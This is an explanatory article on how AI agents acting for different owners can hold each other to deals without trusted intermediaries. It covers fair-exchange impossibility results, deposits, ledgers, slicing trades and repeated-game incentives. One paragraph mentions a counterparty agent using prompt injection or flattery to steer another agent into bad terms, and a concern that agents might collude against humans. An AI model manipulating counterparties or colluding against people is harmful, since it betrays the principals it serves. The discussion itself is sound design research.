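# Mutual Accountability Between Autonomous Agents Without Trusted Intermediaries or Registries

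## What two agents need in order to hold each other to a deal

An AI agent is a software system that acts for its owner without asking for approval at each step. Most agents today use a large language model to plan and ordinary software to carry out the plan. The owner, a person or an organisation, is the agent's principal. When the agents of two principals make a deal, each agent is the other's counterparty, and neither has much reason to believe what the other says. Accountability between them means that the victim of a breach can show that it happened, and that the party who committed it loses something as a result. People mostly rely on third parties for this, such as courts, banks, marketplaces and rating sites. Some agent designs keep a third party, while others try to let the two agents bind themselves to each other directly, with signatures, deposits, locked payments or programs that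 both can inspect.

When two agents trade, one has to go first and risks being cheated by the other. For example, agent A might agree to pay agent B 100 for a dataset that is worth 150 to A and costs B 60 to produce. If both keep the deal, A gains 50 and B gains 40. But if B delivers first, A can keep the data without paying and gain 150. If A pays first, B can keep the 100 without producing the data.

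| What happens | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 50 | 40 |
| B delivers, A does not pay | 150 | −60 |
| A pays, B makes nothing | −100 | 100 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The agent that moves second does better by cheating, and the agent that moves first can predict this. If they are strangers who will never meet again, neither has a reason to go first, so they miss out on a joint gain of 90. Swapping simultaneously would solve the problem, but no exchange of messages between two parties alone can guarantee a fair swap.

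An agent's temptation to cheat is how much more it gains by cheating than by trading honestly. For A this is 100 (150 instead of 50), which is the price. For B it is 60 (100 instead of 40), the cost of the work that B skips. B's figure assumes that B makes the data to order. If the file already exists, B has already spent the 60 and gains nothing by withholding the file, unless another buyer would pay extra to be the only owner. B could also send a cheap file that looks like the dataset. This would earn B almost as much as sending nothing, and A may not notice for weeks.

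### Promise, evidence and cost

Accountability in the dataset deal requires three things. First, A and B need a binding promise, one that fixes what each owes in terms that neither can later rewrite or disown. Second, they need evidence of any breach that will convince whoever decides on the consequences, not only the victim. Third, an agent that breaks the promise has to suffer some loss for it.

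Evidence and cost multiply. Write *g* for what a party gains by cheating, over and above honest trade, *L* for what it loses if the victim proves the breach, and *p* for the chance that the victim can prove it. A party that cares only about its average return will keep the deal if

*p* × *L* > *g*.

With perfect evidence, A must stand to lose more than 100 and B more than 60. If the evidence holds up only half the time, these figures double to 200 and 120. If it never holds up (*p* = 0), no penalty is large enough. Penalizing honest agents by mistake also matters. Suppose B has 120 at risk and does everything right, but still has a one in three chance of being penalized. The expected loss is 40, which is B's entire profit, so B might as well refuse the deal.

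The inequality also assumes that each party cares about losing its deposit. Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that a deposit does little to deter an attacker who is willing to give it up to do damage, or whose gain from cheating exceeds the largest possible penalty.

Designs with a part missing are easy to find. Suppose B signs a promise to deliver, takes A's money and sends nothing. A has a promise that B cannot deny and perhaps some evidence, but B can drop the name it signed under and return tomorrow under another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that deterrents such as dismissal or liability don't work on agents because their identities are transient. They want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent. That helps A only if A can identify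 and reach that person or organisation.

A deposit can also fail if nobody can tell a bad dataset from a good one, because then nobody can say whether B should lose the 120 it locked up. Hu and Rong list reliable fault-finding among the assumptions on which every deposit scheme rests. When the goods are information, it is the hardest of those assumptions to meet.

Other systems record only one half of a deal. x402 is a protocol that software uses to pay for web resources. An agent asks a server for a resource, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment authorisation, which a go-between called a facilitator submits to a public ledger. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exchange between agent and server takes place off the ledger. If A bought its dataset this way, it could use the ledger to prove that it had paid, but not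 that B had sent nothing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests tying each claim of service to a signed delivery receipt. This helps, but if the buyer has to sign the receipt, a dishonest buyer can refuse.

A strong enough promise can make the other two parts unnecessary. If money and data change hands in one step that neither side can interrupt, there is no breach to prove or punish. Much cryptographic work on exchange aims for this, and the difficulty is how much that step can check about the data.

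### The basic tools

A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. A formula combines the message and the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check using the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. If B signs "I will deliver this file for 100", A can show the statement to others, and B cannot plausibly disown it. The signature proves that someone with B's key agreed to those words, but not who that was or whether the words are true.

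A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. So B can send the hash before the payment and the file afterwards, and A can check that they match. This check detects a substituted file, but not one that was worthless to begin with.

A **public ledger**, such as a blockchain, is a shared record that many computers keep, so that none of them can change it alone. A **smart contract** is a program on such a ledger that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. A could put 100 into a contract with the rule that B collects on supplying a file with a certain hash. A then cannot take the money back unless the rules allow it. But the rules can refer only to what is on the ledger or what somebody reports to it. The program can check by itself that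 the file's hash matches, but it has to rely on someone's report that the data is accurate.

**Remote attestation** is a hardware-signed report of which program is running on a distant machine. The processor contains a key that traces back to its manufacturer. It computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it, and the other side compares that hash with the hash of the program it expected. B could use this to show A that it runs particular delivery software without letting A into its computer. A then has to trust the manufacturer, and Hu and Rong list side-channel leaks and supply-chain tampering among the risks. Even an agent running exactly the code it attested to can still respond foolishly to a misleading message.

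Names are the weak point of all these tools because key pairs are so easy to create. **Identity reset** (many sources call it whitewashing) means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. **Sybil identities** are many names that one party secretly runs, for instance to praise itself or split a risk into pieces too small for anyone to pursue.

x402 gives an idea of how cheap a false history can be. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, one of the ledgers that x402 uses, from 491,587 paying addresses. In 21.2 per cent of them the money went from an address to itself or around a provably closed loop, and in another 63.8 per cent both ends belonged to one linked cluster of addresses. A cluster may be a legitimate company that moves money among its customers' wallets, and Ling and colleagues do not claim that one owner stands behind each. Still, they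 estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $355,583 in ledger fees, roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, and under x402 the facilitators pay those fees. A counterparty with ten thousand past transactions may have done business with nobody but itself.

### Trade between agents today

Agents with different owners already make deals. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a market in its internal chat system, where agents acting for employees posted items, made offers and closed sales. Once the market opened, no agent asked its human for approval. Four versions of the market ran in parallel, and employees exchanged goods according to the sales made in one of them. Because the owners were colleagues, anyone who failed to hand over what their agent had sold would presumably have faced complaints at work, a pressure that is absent when the owners are strangers.

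In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions with each other (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). By November, rival AI firms were reportedly working together on common protocols for agents (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026).

The amount of real trade is hard to determine because the ledger doesn't show who controls a payment. Ling and colleagues counted $44.1 million in x402 payments on Base over 280 days ending in June 2026, averaging about 32 cents each. Removing the loops and self-payments they could prove left at most $20.3 million of real trade. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that they could name from the protocol's catalogue. The real total is somewhere between these last two figures, which differ by a factor of about a hundred.

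Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and that agents facing outsiders mostly had narrow tasks and strict guardrails. They also saw consumers' agents starting to use companies' services. They distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments in which nobody governs the whole. A and B are in an open environment, where distrust is the default and each side has to verify and contain every interaction.

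The case for working on this now rests less on present volume than on where things are heading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that, by default, an agent economy will emerge by accident and have porous borders with the human one, because closing those borders later would take coordination among many parties. If that is right, whatever agents happen to be using to deal with strangers will become the established rules.

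The largest public effort named in this area is Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives its budget as £49.8 million. The programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes the goal as infrastructure for agents to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries", where a contract can be any agreed protocol, not only a legal document. According to the thesis, two people's agents would today probably have to meet on a shared platform, which would then control identity, rules and fees and could see everything. The thesis also lists things software can do that people cannot, such as letting a counterparty read its code and simulate its behaviour, or verifiably binding itself to a future action.

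The programme funds open-source tools, basic research and an "Arena" for testing both. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, agents in the Arena will run small organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products, while hostile teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The initial prize pool is £8 million. In its February call, ARIA expected the Arena to be live by the fourth quarter; the date is now early 2027. Adversarial results from the Arena could be very useful, since much of the argument about these designs relies on reasoning about attacks rather than on tests against capable agents.

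In one early project, ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro reports that language-model agents that did not trust each other could negotiate a contract, write it as a smart contract and put it on a blockchain. Marro says the resulting enforcement "cannot be undermined", which holds only for the part of the deal that the code covers. For example, a contract that checks only a file's hash before paying will pay even if the file is useless.

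The programme thesis also makes a bigger assumption, that coordination can be improved separately from intelligence and alignment, even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". This is sensible up to a point, since a deposit works the same way whatever the motives of the agent that posts it. But Hu and Rong describe weaknesses in language models that can affect the deal's terms. A counterparty's message can carry hidden instructions (prompt injection) or wear the agent down with flattery and nudges. If B talks A into accepting terms that A's principal would never have wanted, a binding mechanism will enforce those terms too. ARIA plans work on guardrails for negotiation, and lists among its open concerns that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against humans.

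### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong sort the reasons one agent might trust another into six models. A *Brief* is a verifiable credential issued by a third party or by the agent itself. It is only as reliable as its issuer, and it may remain in use after the agent stops behaving well. A *Claim* is what an agent says about itself, such as the "AgentCard" that each agent publishes under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, and an agent can easily lie in one. *Proof* is cryptographic evidence of what an agent did or which program it ran. *Stake* is a deposit that the agent loses for misconduct. *Reputation* is based on other parties' experience with the agent. False reviews, new identities and agents that behave well until a lot is at risk can make it misleading. *Constraint* limits what an agent can do, so that less depends on its goodwill.

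In the dataset deal, the Claims and Briefs models help A decide whether B is the right sort of seller. Proof provides evidence, while Stake and Reputation provide the penalty for breaking the deal. Constraint mainly limits the loss. If A's principal has capped A's payments at 20 each, B cannot take 100 in one payment and disappear.

Hu and Rong compare the assumptions and known attacks of existing protocols, including ERC-8004, a proposed set of agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, and conclude that no single model is enough. They would rely on Proof and Stake for actions with serious consequences, and use Briefs for identity and Reputation to rank candidates, but never as a substitute for the harder checks. They did not test this combination, so the case for it is plausible but unproven. Adding layers also has drawbacks, since Proof takes computing power and large deposits favour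 agents with rich owners.

### Four questions for any design

We can compare such different mechanisms by asking the same questions about each. Who must A and B trust, including chip makers, ledger operators and the people who wrote the code? What must be checkable, and who must be able to check it? How much money does each side lock up, and for how long? What can a cheat still gain when everything works as intended?

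Payment in advance, with no deposit from either side, is a useful baseline. A has to trust only B, and the delivery doesn't need to be verifiable because no penalty depends on it. But A could lose the 100 it pays, and B can gain 60 more by cheating than by delivering. A deposit of 120 from B would remove that temptation even if A could prove a breach only slightly more than half the time. It would also tie up three times B's profit on the deal, and a person or program would have to decide whether the dataset was good enough.

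## Why two agents alone cannot guarantee a fair swap

In cryptography, a fair exchange is a swap in which either both sides get what they agreed on or neither gets anything. Examples include paying for a file and signing a contract, where neither side wants to be the only one bound. Researchers have known since 1980 that two parties who can only send each other messages cannot guarantee a fair exchange, however good their cryptography. The proof is short, but its assumptions matter because any design that lets two agents bind each other has to drop or weaken one of them.

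### What counts as fair

*Fair Exchange* (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, 2003) describes two parties who each hold an item and a description of what they want for it. A fair exchange protocol specifies who sends what and when, and must meet three requirements. *Effectiveness* means that each party ends up with the other's item if both follow the rules, both items match their descriptions, and neither party wants to back out. Without this requirement, a protocol in which nobody ever sends anything would qualify. *Termination* means that a party who follows the rules eventually learns whether the swap succeeded or failed. *Fairness* means that if somebody breaks the rules, or an item does not match its description, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

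In a later survey, also titled *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw use a property sale to show why termination matters. The seller signs a letter stating that the property passes to the buyer once the buyer signs too, and that the buyer then owes the price. Neither can end up with both the property and the money. But the buyer can wait years before signing, and meanwhile the seller cannot sell to anyone else or even be sure of still owning the property.

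Fairness also protects a buyer only as well as the item's description captures what the buyer wants. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a text on some subject and checks it for certain keywords. A seller who knows the keywords can paste them into any text, and the swap still counts as fair.

When a swap goes wrong, the remedy can come from the system or from outside it, and it can be the promised item or something of equal value. Pagnia and colleagues grade the possibilities from F6 down to F0. In the examples below, B has taken A's 100 and is holding back the dataset.

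| Level | What the honest party can count on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F6 | The system restores fairness without the cheat's cooperation | A program that already holds the file releases it to A |
| F5 | The system restores fairness with the cheat's eventual cooperation, which it can force | B's hosting company opens B's storage on an arbiter's signed order |
| F4 | The system pays compensation | A automatically receives B's deposit |
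| F3 | An outside dispute restores fairness without the cheat's cooperation | A bailiff recovers A's money |
| F2 | An outside dispute restores fairness once the cheat gives in | A court orders B to deliver, and B does |
| F1 | An outside dispute ends in compensation | A court awards A damages |
| F0 | Nothing | A has lost 100 |

Compensation ranks low because the honest party wanted the item rather than money. An agent that buys data purely for profit might not mind a payout that matches the 150 the data is worth to it. But compensation also lets a buyer who has received the file deny it and collect the money as well. Levels F1 to F3 need a court that accepts the evidence and can reach the cheater, and Torabi Dashti and Mauw warn that the person behind an electronic agent may be impossible to trace. The impossibility theorems concern the top of the scale, where an honest party never has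 to pursue anybody.

### The message that one side can withhold

Suppose B sends A the encrypted dataset. B risks nothing, because A cannot read it. The agents then only have to swap two short strings, B's decryption key and A's signature on a payment of 100. They may exchange as many messages as they like, and may split or scramble the strings in any way.

The protocol has to end with A holding the key, so there must be a first message after which A can work the key out. Say it is message 20. B must have sent it, because an agent learns nothing from its own messages, so message 20 cannot also be the one that first lets B work out A's signature. If B can work out the signature before message 20, B can refuse to send that message and keep the payment, leaving A with a file it cannot read. If B can work it out only after a later message, A can stop after message 20 and keep the data without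 paying.

Even and Yacobi made this argument in 1980, and Rabin independently made a similar one in 1981. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, who quote both, point out that it assumes very little. It holds even if every message arrives on time, since a cheating agent only has to stop sending messages at the right moment. Better encryption changes what each message reveals, but one agent still gets what it wants before the other does.

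An agent that sees the result of a joint computation first can exploit it even before anything changes hands. *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* considers a buyer, A, with a secret bid and a seller, B, with a secret minimum price, who use a cryptographic protocol to compute the midpoint without revealing either number. If A bids 150 and B's minimum is 60, the price is 105. If B sees this result first, it can use its own minimum to calculate A's bid (2 × 105 − 60 = 150), break the connection as if by accident, and come back with a minimum of 150. If A repeats its bid, it pays 150 and gains nothing from the trade.

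A swap can also fail when nobody is dishonest. On a network with no upper limit on how long a message can take, A can't tell whether B has crashed or the message containing the key is slow. If A cancels the payment, B may turn out to have sent the key already. If A keeps waiting, it may wait forever. Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that a protocol for fair exchange on such a network would also solve consensus, the problem of getting several computers to settle on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus there if even one computer may crash. *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) showed that the link between the two problems is looser than this suggests, since some failure detectors (components that report when another computer has crashed) make fair exchange possible but not consensus,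 and others do the reverse.

The obstacles identified by Pagnia and Gärtner and by Even and Yacobi call for different remedies. If messages reliably arrive within a known time, A can set a deadline and trust it. But a deadline does not help A if B already has the payment and is deliberately withholding the key.

### What chance can and cannot do

The decisive message is dangerous partly because both sides know which one it is. A protocol could choose the decisive message at random, so that a cheat never knows when to stop. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved a bound on how much this can help.

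Cleve studied how two parties can flip a coin by exchanging messages. They could do this if they had a way to exchange fairly. Each party picks a random bit in secret, they swap bits fairly, and the coin is heads if the bits match. If one party backs out before learning anything, the other flips a coin alone. So any limit on flipping coins this way is also a limit on fair exchange.

At every point in the protocol, each party has a fallback result that it would announce if the other quit. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent and agree only by luck. After the last message, they should agree. Somewhere in between the agreement must improve, and at that step one party's fallback already reflects the outcome better than the other's does. A cheat can run the honest program, look at its own fallback at that step, and quit if it dislikes the result. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 simple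 cheats of this kind for a protocol with *r* rounds and shows that at least one of them shifts the honest party's coin away from 50:50 by

*ε* / (4*r* + 1) or more,

where *ε* is how far the chance that two honest parties agree exceeds one half. If honest parties always agree, *ε* is one half and the bias is at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With 100 rounds that is about an eighth of a percentage point. To get it below one in a million takes roughly 125,000 rounds.

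This limit is weaker than Even and Yacobi's because it allows the advantage to shrink as the conversation gets longer. Cleve also gave a protocol in which the bias is at most on the order of 1/√*r*. B first sends *r* encrypted random bits. In each round, A adds a random bit of its own and B opens one of the encrypted bits. The majority over all rounds decides the coin toss. If B refuses to open a bit, A fills in the rest at random. B gains little by refusing, because one withheld bit seldom changes the majority.

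### Ways to shrink the advantage

A and B can take turns releasing the decryption key and the payment signature one bit at a time. Each bit must come with a proof that it belongs to the real string, or either agent could cheat by sending false bits. If B quits early, it is at most one bit ahead, so A needs at most about twice as many guesses as B to find the rest.

This works as long as both can guess at about the same speed. Suppose A can try a billion strings a second and B a trillion, and B stops the exchange when it lacks 50 bits and A lacks 51. B then needs at most 19 minutes to find its missing bits, while A needs up to 26 days. The agents' owners may well differ this much in computing power, and a cheat can rent more for an afternoon. Delay can also destroy the value of what A or B recovers. After 26 days a price forecast is worthless, and a payment signature may draw on an account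 the payer has since emptied.

*Timed Commitments*, by Boneh and Naor, reduces the imbalance. Its commitments hide a value that the receiver can force open through a long calculation whose steps must run one after another. Extra machines therefore help little, and if one party quits early, both need comparable time to recover the signatures. The speed of a single processor still matters, but it usually varies less between parties than the number of machines they can hire.

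In *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*, Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues have the parties exchange partial commitments piece by piece, so that neither ever gets far ahead. The protocol works even when the parties have very different computing power, but according to the conference version, it needs a judge if there is a dispute.

Another approach gives each agent's computer a security module, a sealed processor that runs a known program and that its owner cannot open. The modules trust each other and encrypt their messages, but the messages pass through the two computers, whose owners can block them. The modules can swap the dataset and the payment and check both before either owner sees anything. They then have to agree to release the items, and a dishonest owner can try to block the message that would release the item due to the other side. Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues prove in *Gracefully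 Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules* (2005) that no deterministic protocol can prevent this if half the owners may be dishonest, which with two agents means just one.

One remedy is to hide which step is the final one. One module secretly picks a random number, and the modules then exchange that many rounds of fake messages, identical in size and pattern to the real ones that follow. If a message goes missing during the fake rounds, the modules abort and neither owner gets anything. A cheat therefore has to guess which round is real. The chance of an unfair result is inversely proportional to the average number of rounds, so halving the risk requires doubling that average.

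That chance applies to each attempt. A cheat that guesses wrong loses only time, and A may blame the failure on a bad connection. If B can keep returning under new names, it will eventually succeed even with a one in a thousand chance, so the modules work best combined with a penalty for aborted swaps.

### A claimed exception

*Two Party Fair Exchange* (2023) presents a protocol intended to achieve strong fairness between two parties without a third party. It argues that the known impossibility result covers only deterministic protocols and perfect security, and its own protocol is neither deterministic nor perfectly secure.

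Two parties, X and Y, each encrypt their secret with a cipher that would take about 1,000 years to break, and swap the results. Each then prepares a list of about 12,000 entries and picks a random position in it. X puts the real key to its secret at its chosen position and a dummy key everywhere else. Y encrypts its real key with a weak cipher that X could break in a month, puts the result at its own chosen position, and fills the rest with random data.

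First X and then Y reads one entry from the other's list, at the position it drew. They use oblivious transfer, which shows the reader a single entry without revealing to the list's owner which one. The numbers they drew nearly always differ. When they differ, both agents get something useless, Y proves this by sending back the dummy key, and they start again with fresh keys. When the numbers match, Y can read X's secret at once. An honest Y then sends X the key to the weak cipher. If Y disappears instead, X infers that the numbers matched and spends a month breaking the cipher.

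Y still gets X's secret immediately, while X gets Y's after a month. The protocol counts as fair because it treats a secret that X can feasibly compute as one that X already has. This may be good enough for a secret that keeps its value, but not for a payment authorisation or fresh market data.

Y can also disappear after a round in which the numbers differed. X needs a month of computing to distinguish this from real cheating, so Y can waste X's resources while using almost none of its own. X can also stop after reading its entry, before Y has read anything, and spend a month trying to break what it got. One time in 12,000, it will obtain Y's secret and give nothing in return. The odds are poor, but Cleve's theorem would lead one to expect some remaining advantage of this kind.

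The protocol also depends on knowing X's computing power to within a factor of ten. A party with 12,000 times the expected power could break the strong cipher in a month and skip the rest of the protocol. *Two Party Fair Exchange* assumes that both parties encrypt their real secrets and cheat only by going silent, which in practice would require additional cryptographic proofs. With an average of 12,000 rounds and a list of 12,000 entries in each, each side would prepare about 144 million entries to complete one swap. The paper acknowledges that the protocol may never be practical. It shows what is possible under a looser definition of fairness and does not contradict the theorems.

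### When cheating does not pay

A protocol that meets the cryptographic definition has to protect an honest party against anything the other might do, including actions that hurt both parties. An agent that cares only about its principal's profit is easier to guard against. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a taxi passenger who tears a 100-euro note in two and hands the driver one half at the start. The driver gets paid only by finishing the trip, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping the other half. They need no third party as long as both are rational. But a spiteful passenger can still walk off with the other half and leave the driver unpaid.

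*(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (Sandholm and Wang, 2002) uses game theory to work out when self-interested agents can trade safely. It compares exchange with a third party, without one, and with one that gets involved only if the exchange fails. Whether safe exchange is possible depends on the kind of goods, the defection cost (what an agent loses by breaking off the deal), the transaction cost, and the escrow fee.

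In the dataset deal, the agent that moves second can gain by cheating: 60 if it is B, and 100 if it is A. Suppose that cheating would lose either agent 80 in future business. Then the trade is safe if A pays first and unsafe if B delivers first, so the order of moves can decide whether two agents need any further protection. If the goods are split into small parts, a smaller loss is enough to deter cheating, because it has to exceed only what an agent can take in one step.

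If the defection costs are too low, an escrow service that both agents trust makes the trade safe, but the trade is only worthwhile if the service's fee and other costs total less than the joint gain of 90. For payments as small as those typical of x402, even a modest fixed fee can use up the whole gain. Defection costs are hard to rely on because an agent can reduce them to zero by resetting its identity, and its counterparty cannot easily check whether this is possible.

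### Is a public ledger a third party?

Many designs for agents put the deal on a public ledger and are described as free of intermediaries. Whether that description is right depends on what counts as an intermediary.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010), in *Impossibility results on fair exchange*, prove that even on a network with known delivery times, fair exchange needs an identified process that everyone can trust in advance. On this view the ledger is that process, since it receives the items or the money and applies the rules that determine who gets what. *Two Party Fair Exchange* also describes the ledger as standing in for a trusted third party, and objects that such swaps depend on the honesty of the computers that maintain it. If enough of them collude, or ignore B's transactions until a deadline passes, B can lose money without having done anything wrong.

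The opposing argument is that no one person or company occupies the role. Two theoretical results give this some support. Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues (2004), in *Reducing Fair Exchange to Atomic Commit*, cite a result that a group of computers with an honest majority can simulate a trusted third party, given cryptography and known message delivery times. Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite another, that fair exchange is possible if fewer than a third of the participants misbehave and every pair has a direct channel. In both cases A and B have to trust that enough of the group is honest, but they don't have to know which members are.

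A ledger also does well on the two properties that Pagnia and colleagues require of a third party. First, the parties must know which program it runs. They can read a smart contract before sending it money, whereas a marketplace's staff can change their minds. Second, it must eventually respond to every request. A ledger usually does, but a swap with a deadline needs the response before the deadline.

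For the purposes of the theorem, the ledger is a third party. The proof covers only two parties exchanging messages, so it doesn't apply to a swap that depends on other computers behaving properly. In practice, a ledger is still very different from a bank or a platform, because a cheat would have to corrupt many operators instead of one, and none of them can set the terms of the deal. The swap can accurately be described as having "no single trusted intermediary", but "no intermediary" would be inaccurate, especially when the agents reach the ledger through a company, as they do through the facilitators in x402.

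### What each design adds

If two agents expect to meet again, each stands to lose future deals by cheating, and credit limits keep the gain from cheating at each step below the value of those deals. Signed records need a court or some other audience that will act on them, and they reach levels F1 to F3. Deposits can work at F4 if a ledger pays them out automatically, though something still has to establish who broke the deal.

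A hash lock uses a ledger and a clock. The payee can collect only by publishing a secret that the other side needs, so payment and disclosure happen in the same step, provided that both agents can reach the ledger before the deadline. When agents read each other's programs, each settles in advance how it will respond to the other, but they then need evidence, for instance from attested hardware, that the program they read is the one running. Attestation depends on the hardware's manufacturer, and so does a contract that runs inside the hardware. Simple escrow involves a third party in every deal. Other protocols call an arbiter only in a dispute, but the arbiter must still be available when A or B calls.

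## Repeated dealings, small steps and credit limits

The simplest penalty for cheating is that the victim stops dealing with the cheat. It needs no court, deposit or ledger, and the victim doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. If B sends A a worthless file, A buys elsewhere next time. But the cheat loses only its future business with the victim, so this penalty works only if that business is worth a lot or the cheat can't take much at once.

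### When future business is enough

Suppose A needs a new dataset every week and B can supply it on the terms used so far, so each honest deal gains A 50 and B 40. If either agent cheats, the other never deals with it again. The effect of this threat depends on the discount factor *δ*, the value today of gaining 1 in the next deal. It reflects patience and the chance that there will be a next deal. For agents that trade every few minutes, interest hardly matters and *δ* is close to the chance of a next deal.

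If B delivers first, A can pay every time and collect 50 + 50*δ* + 50*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − *δ*). Or A can keep one dataset without paying, gain 150, and get nothing afterwards. A does at least as well by paying if

50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 150, which means *δ* ≥ 2/3.

If A pays first, B compares 40/(1 − *δ*) with the 100 it could take at once, and delivers if *δ* is at least 0.6. More generally, an agent that earns *h* from an honest deal and could gain *g* more by cheating will stay honest if *δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *h*). If *δ* is the chance of another deal, A must expect at least three deals in total to stay honest, and B at least 2.5.

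The price affects these thresholds. If A pays first and offers 120 instead of 100, B delivers at any *δ* of at least 0.5, because the relationship is now worth more to B. The extra 20 comes out of A's gain, which falls from 50 to 30. If B delivers first, a higher price raises the threshold, because A has more to gain by not paying.

Slow detection also raises the threshold. Suppose A pays first, B sends junk that looks like data, and A notices only after three deals. B then collects 100 three times before losing the relationship, and stays honest only if *δ*³ ≥ 0.6, or *δ* ≥ 0.84. The relationship must therefore be expected to last more than six deals, instead of two and a half. But if A leaves after any file that looks bad, and one good file in ten looks bad to A, even a perfectly honest relationship will last only ten deals on average.

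The calculation fails if both agents know which deal is the last. A has no reason to pay for the tenth dataset if there won't be an eleventh. B can predict this and won't deliver the tenth, so the ninth becomes the last deal in practice, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first week. An uncertain end avoids the problem as long as the chance of another deal stays above the threshold. But a principal that plans to shut its agent down on Friday knows which deal is the last, while the counterparty still expects more.

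### Cutting one deal into slices

Two agents trading only a single dataset can give each other a reason to complete the deal by exchanging it in steps. Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, proposed splitting the goods and the payment so that at each step both agents gain more from continuing than from leaving with what they have.

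Suppose B cuts the dataset into ten equal slices. Each slice costs B 6 to produce and is worth 15 to A. A pays 10 for each slice after receiving it. Before each payment, A compares the 10 it owes with the profit it can still expect.

| Slice A has just received | A owes | A's profit from the remaining slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 10 | 25 |
| 8th | 10 | 10 |
| 9th | 10 | 5 |
| 10th | 10 | 0 |

A has good reason to pay for the fifth slice and breaks even on the eighth, but gains by cheating on the last two. B can work this out too, so it won't deliver the ninth slice. A can then expect nothing after the eighth and has no reason to pay for it, so B won't deliver that one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier slice, back to the first, so two strangers who know the number of slices are no better off than before.

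But slicing reduces the loss needed to deter cheating. If A would lose at least 10 in some other way by cheating, A will pay for the last slice and therefore for all the earlier ones. Without slices, the loss would have to be at least 100. This loss is the defection cost in Sandholm and Wang's analysis, and it could come from losing future business or having to set up a new identity. With a hundred slices, a defection cost of 1 would be enough, but the agents would have to make a hundred payments and cover the fees.

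An unknown end also works. If B sells a live feed with no planned last slice, A weighs the 10 it gains by not paying now against the 5 it would gain from every later slice, and pays if *δ* is at least 2/3. The threshold is the same as for weekly datasets, but it is easier to meet because the next slice may be only seconds away, and B is much more likely to still be there in ten seconds than in a week.

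The agents can do better still by varying the payments. Despotovic and Aberer's *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods* gives the limits within which the total payment must stay. For the dataset, after *k* slices A must have paid at least 15*k* − 50, because otherwise it owes more than the remaining slices are worth to it. It must have paid at most 6*k* + 40, because otherwise B would save more by stopping than it could still collect. B can safely deliver the next slice if the total paid so far is within the upper limit now and will meet the lower limit once the slice arrives.

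After eight slices, any total payment from 85 to 88 satisfies both conditions. After nine, A would need to have paid 100 already, but B has a reason to continue only if A has paid no more than 94. The gap of 6 is B's cost for the last slice. Flexible payments therefore reduce the defection cost needed from 10 to 6, and this cost can fall on either agent or be split between them. If the parts are unequal, Despotovic and Aberer's scheduling algorithm is designed to leave for the end a part that is cheap for the seller to produce and valuable to the buyer.

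If a gap remains, one agent can accept a small risk. Suppose A has paid 94 and B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A will pay the last 6. B makes 40 if A pays and 34 if A vanishes, so its expected profit is 39.4. Most businesses would accept that. But B needs a basis for its 90 per cent estimate, such as its own experience with A or ratings shared by others.

Slicing works only for some goods. Despotovic and Aberer assume that the parts can arrive in any order and that both agents know what each part costs and is worth. But A has little reason to reveal that it values the data at 150. The value may also not be spread evenly across the parts. Nine tenths of a training set may be nearly as good as the whole, while a program with a tenth missing may not run. Sandholm and Lesser found a fast algorithm for planning the sequence when the parts are independent, but the problem is intractable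 in general when the value of one part depends on the others.

### Why strangers have to start small

If A cheats B, it may find another seller next week that has never heard of either of them. So far we have ruled this out by assuming that a cheat gains nothing after losing its partner. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023), which builds on their 1996 paper, models a setting where people meet partners at random and continue for as long as both want to. Nobody has any record of anyone else's past, so a returning cheat looks exactly like a newcomer. Agents that can change their names at will are in much the same position.

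In this world, the worst penalty a victim can impose is making the cheat start again with someone new, because the cheat can always leave. If new relationships were as good as old ones, A could cheat a different seller every week and gain 150 each time. To deter this, a new relationship has to be worth less than an established one, by enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Delays in finding a partner or expensive gifts at the beginning could achieve this. Ghosh and Ray show that gradual growth is enough on its own.

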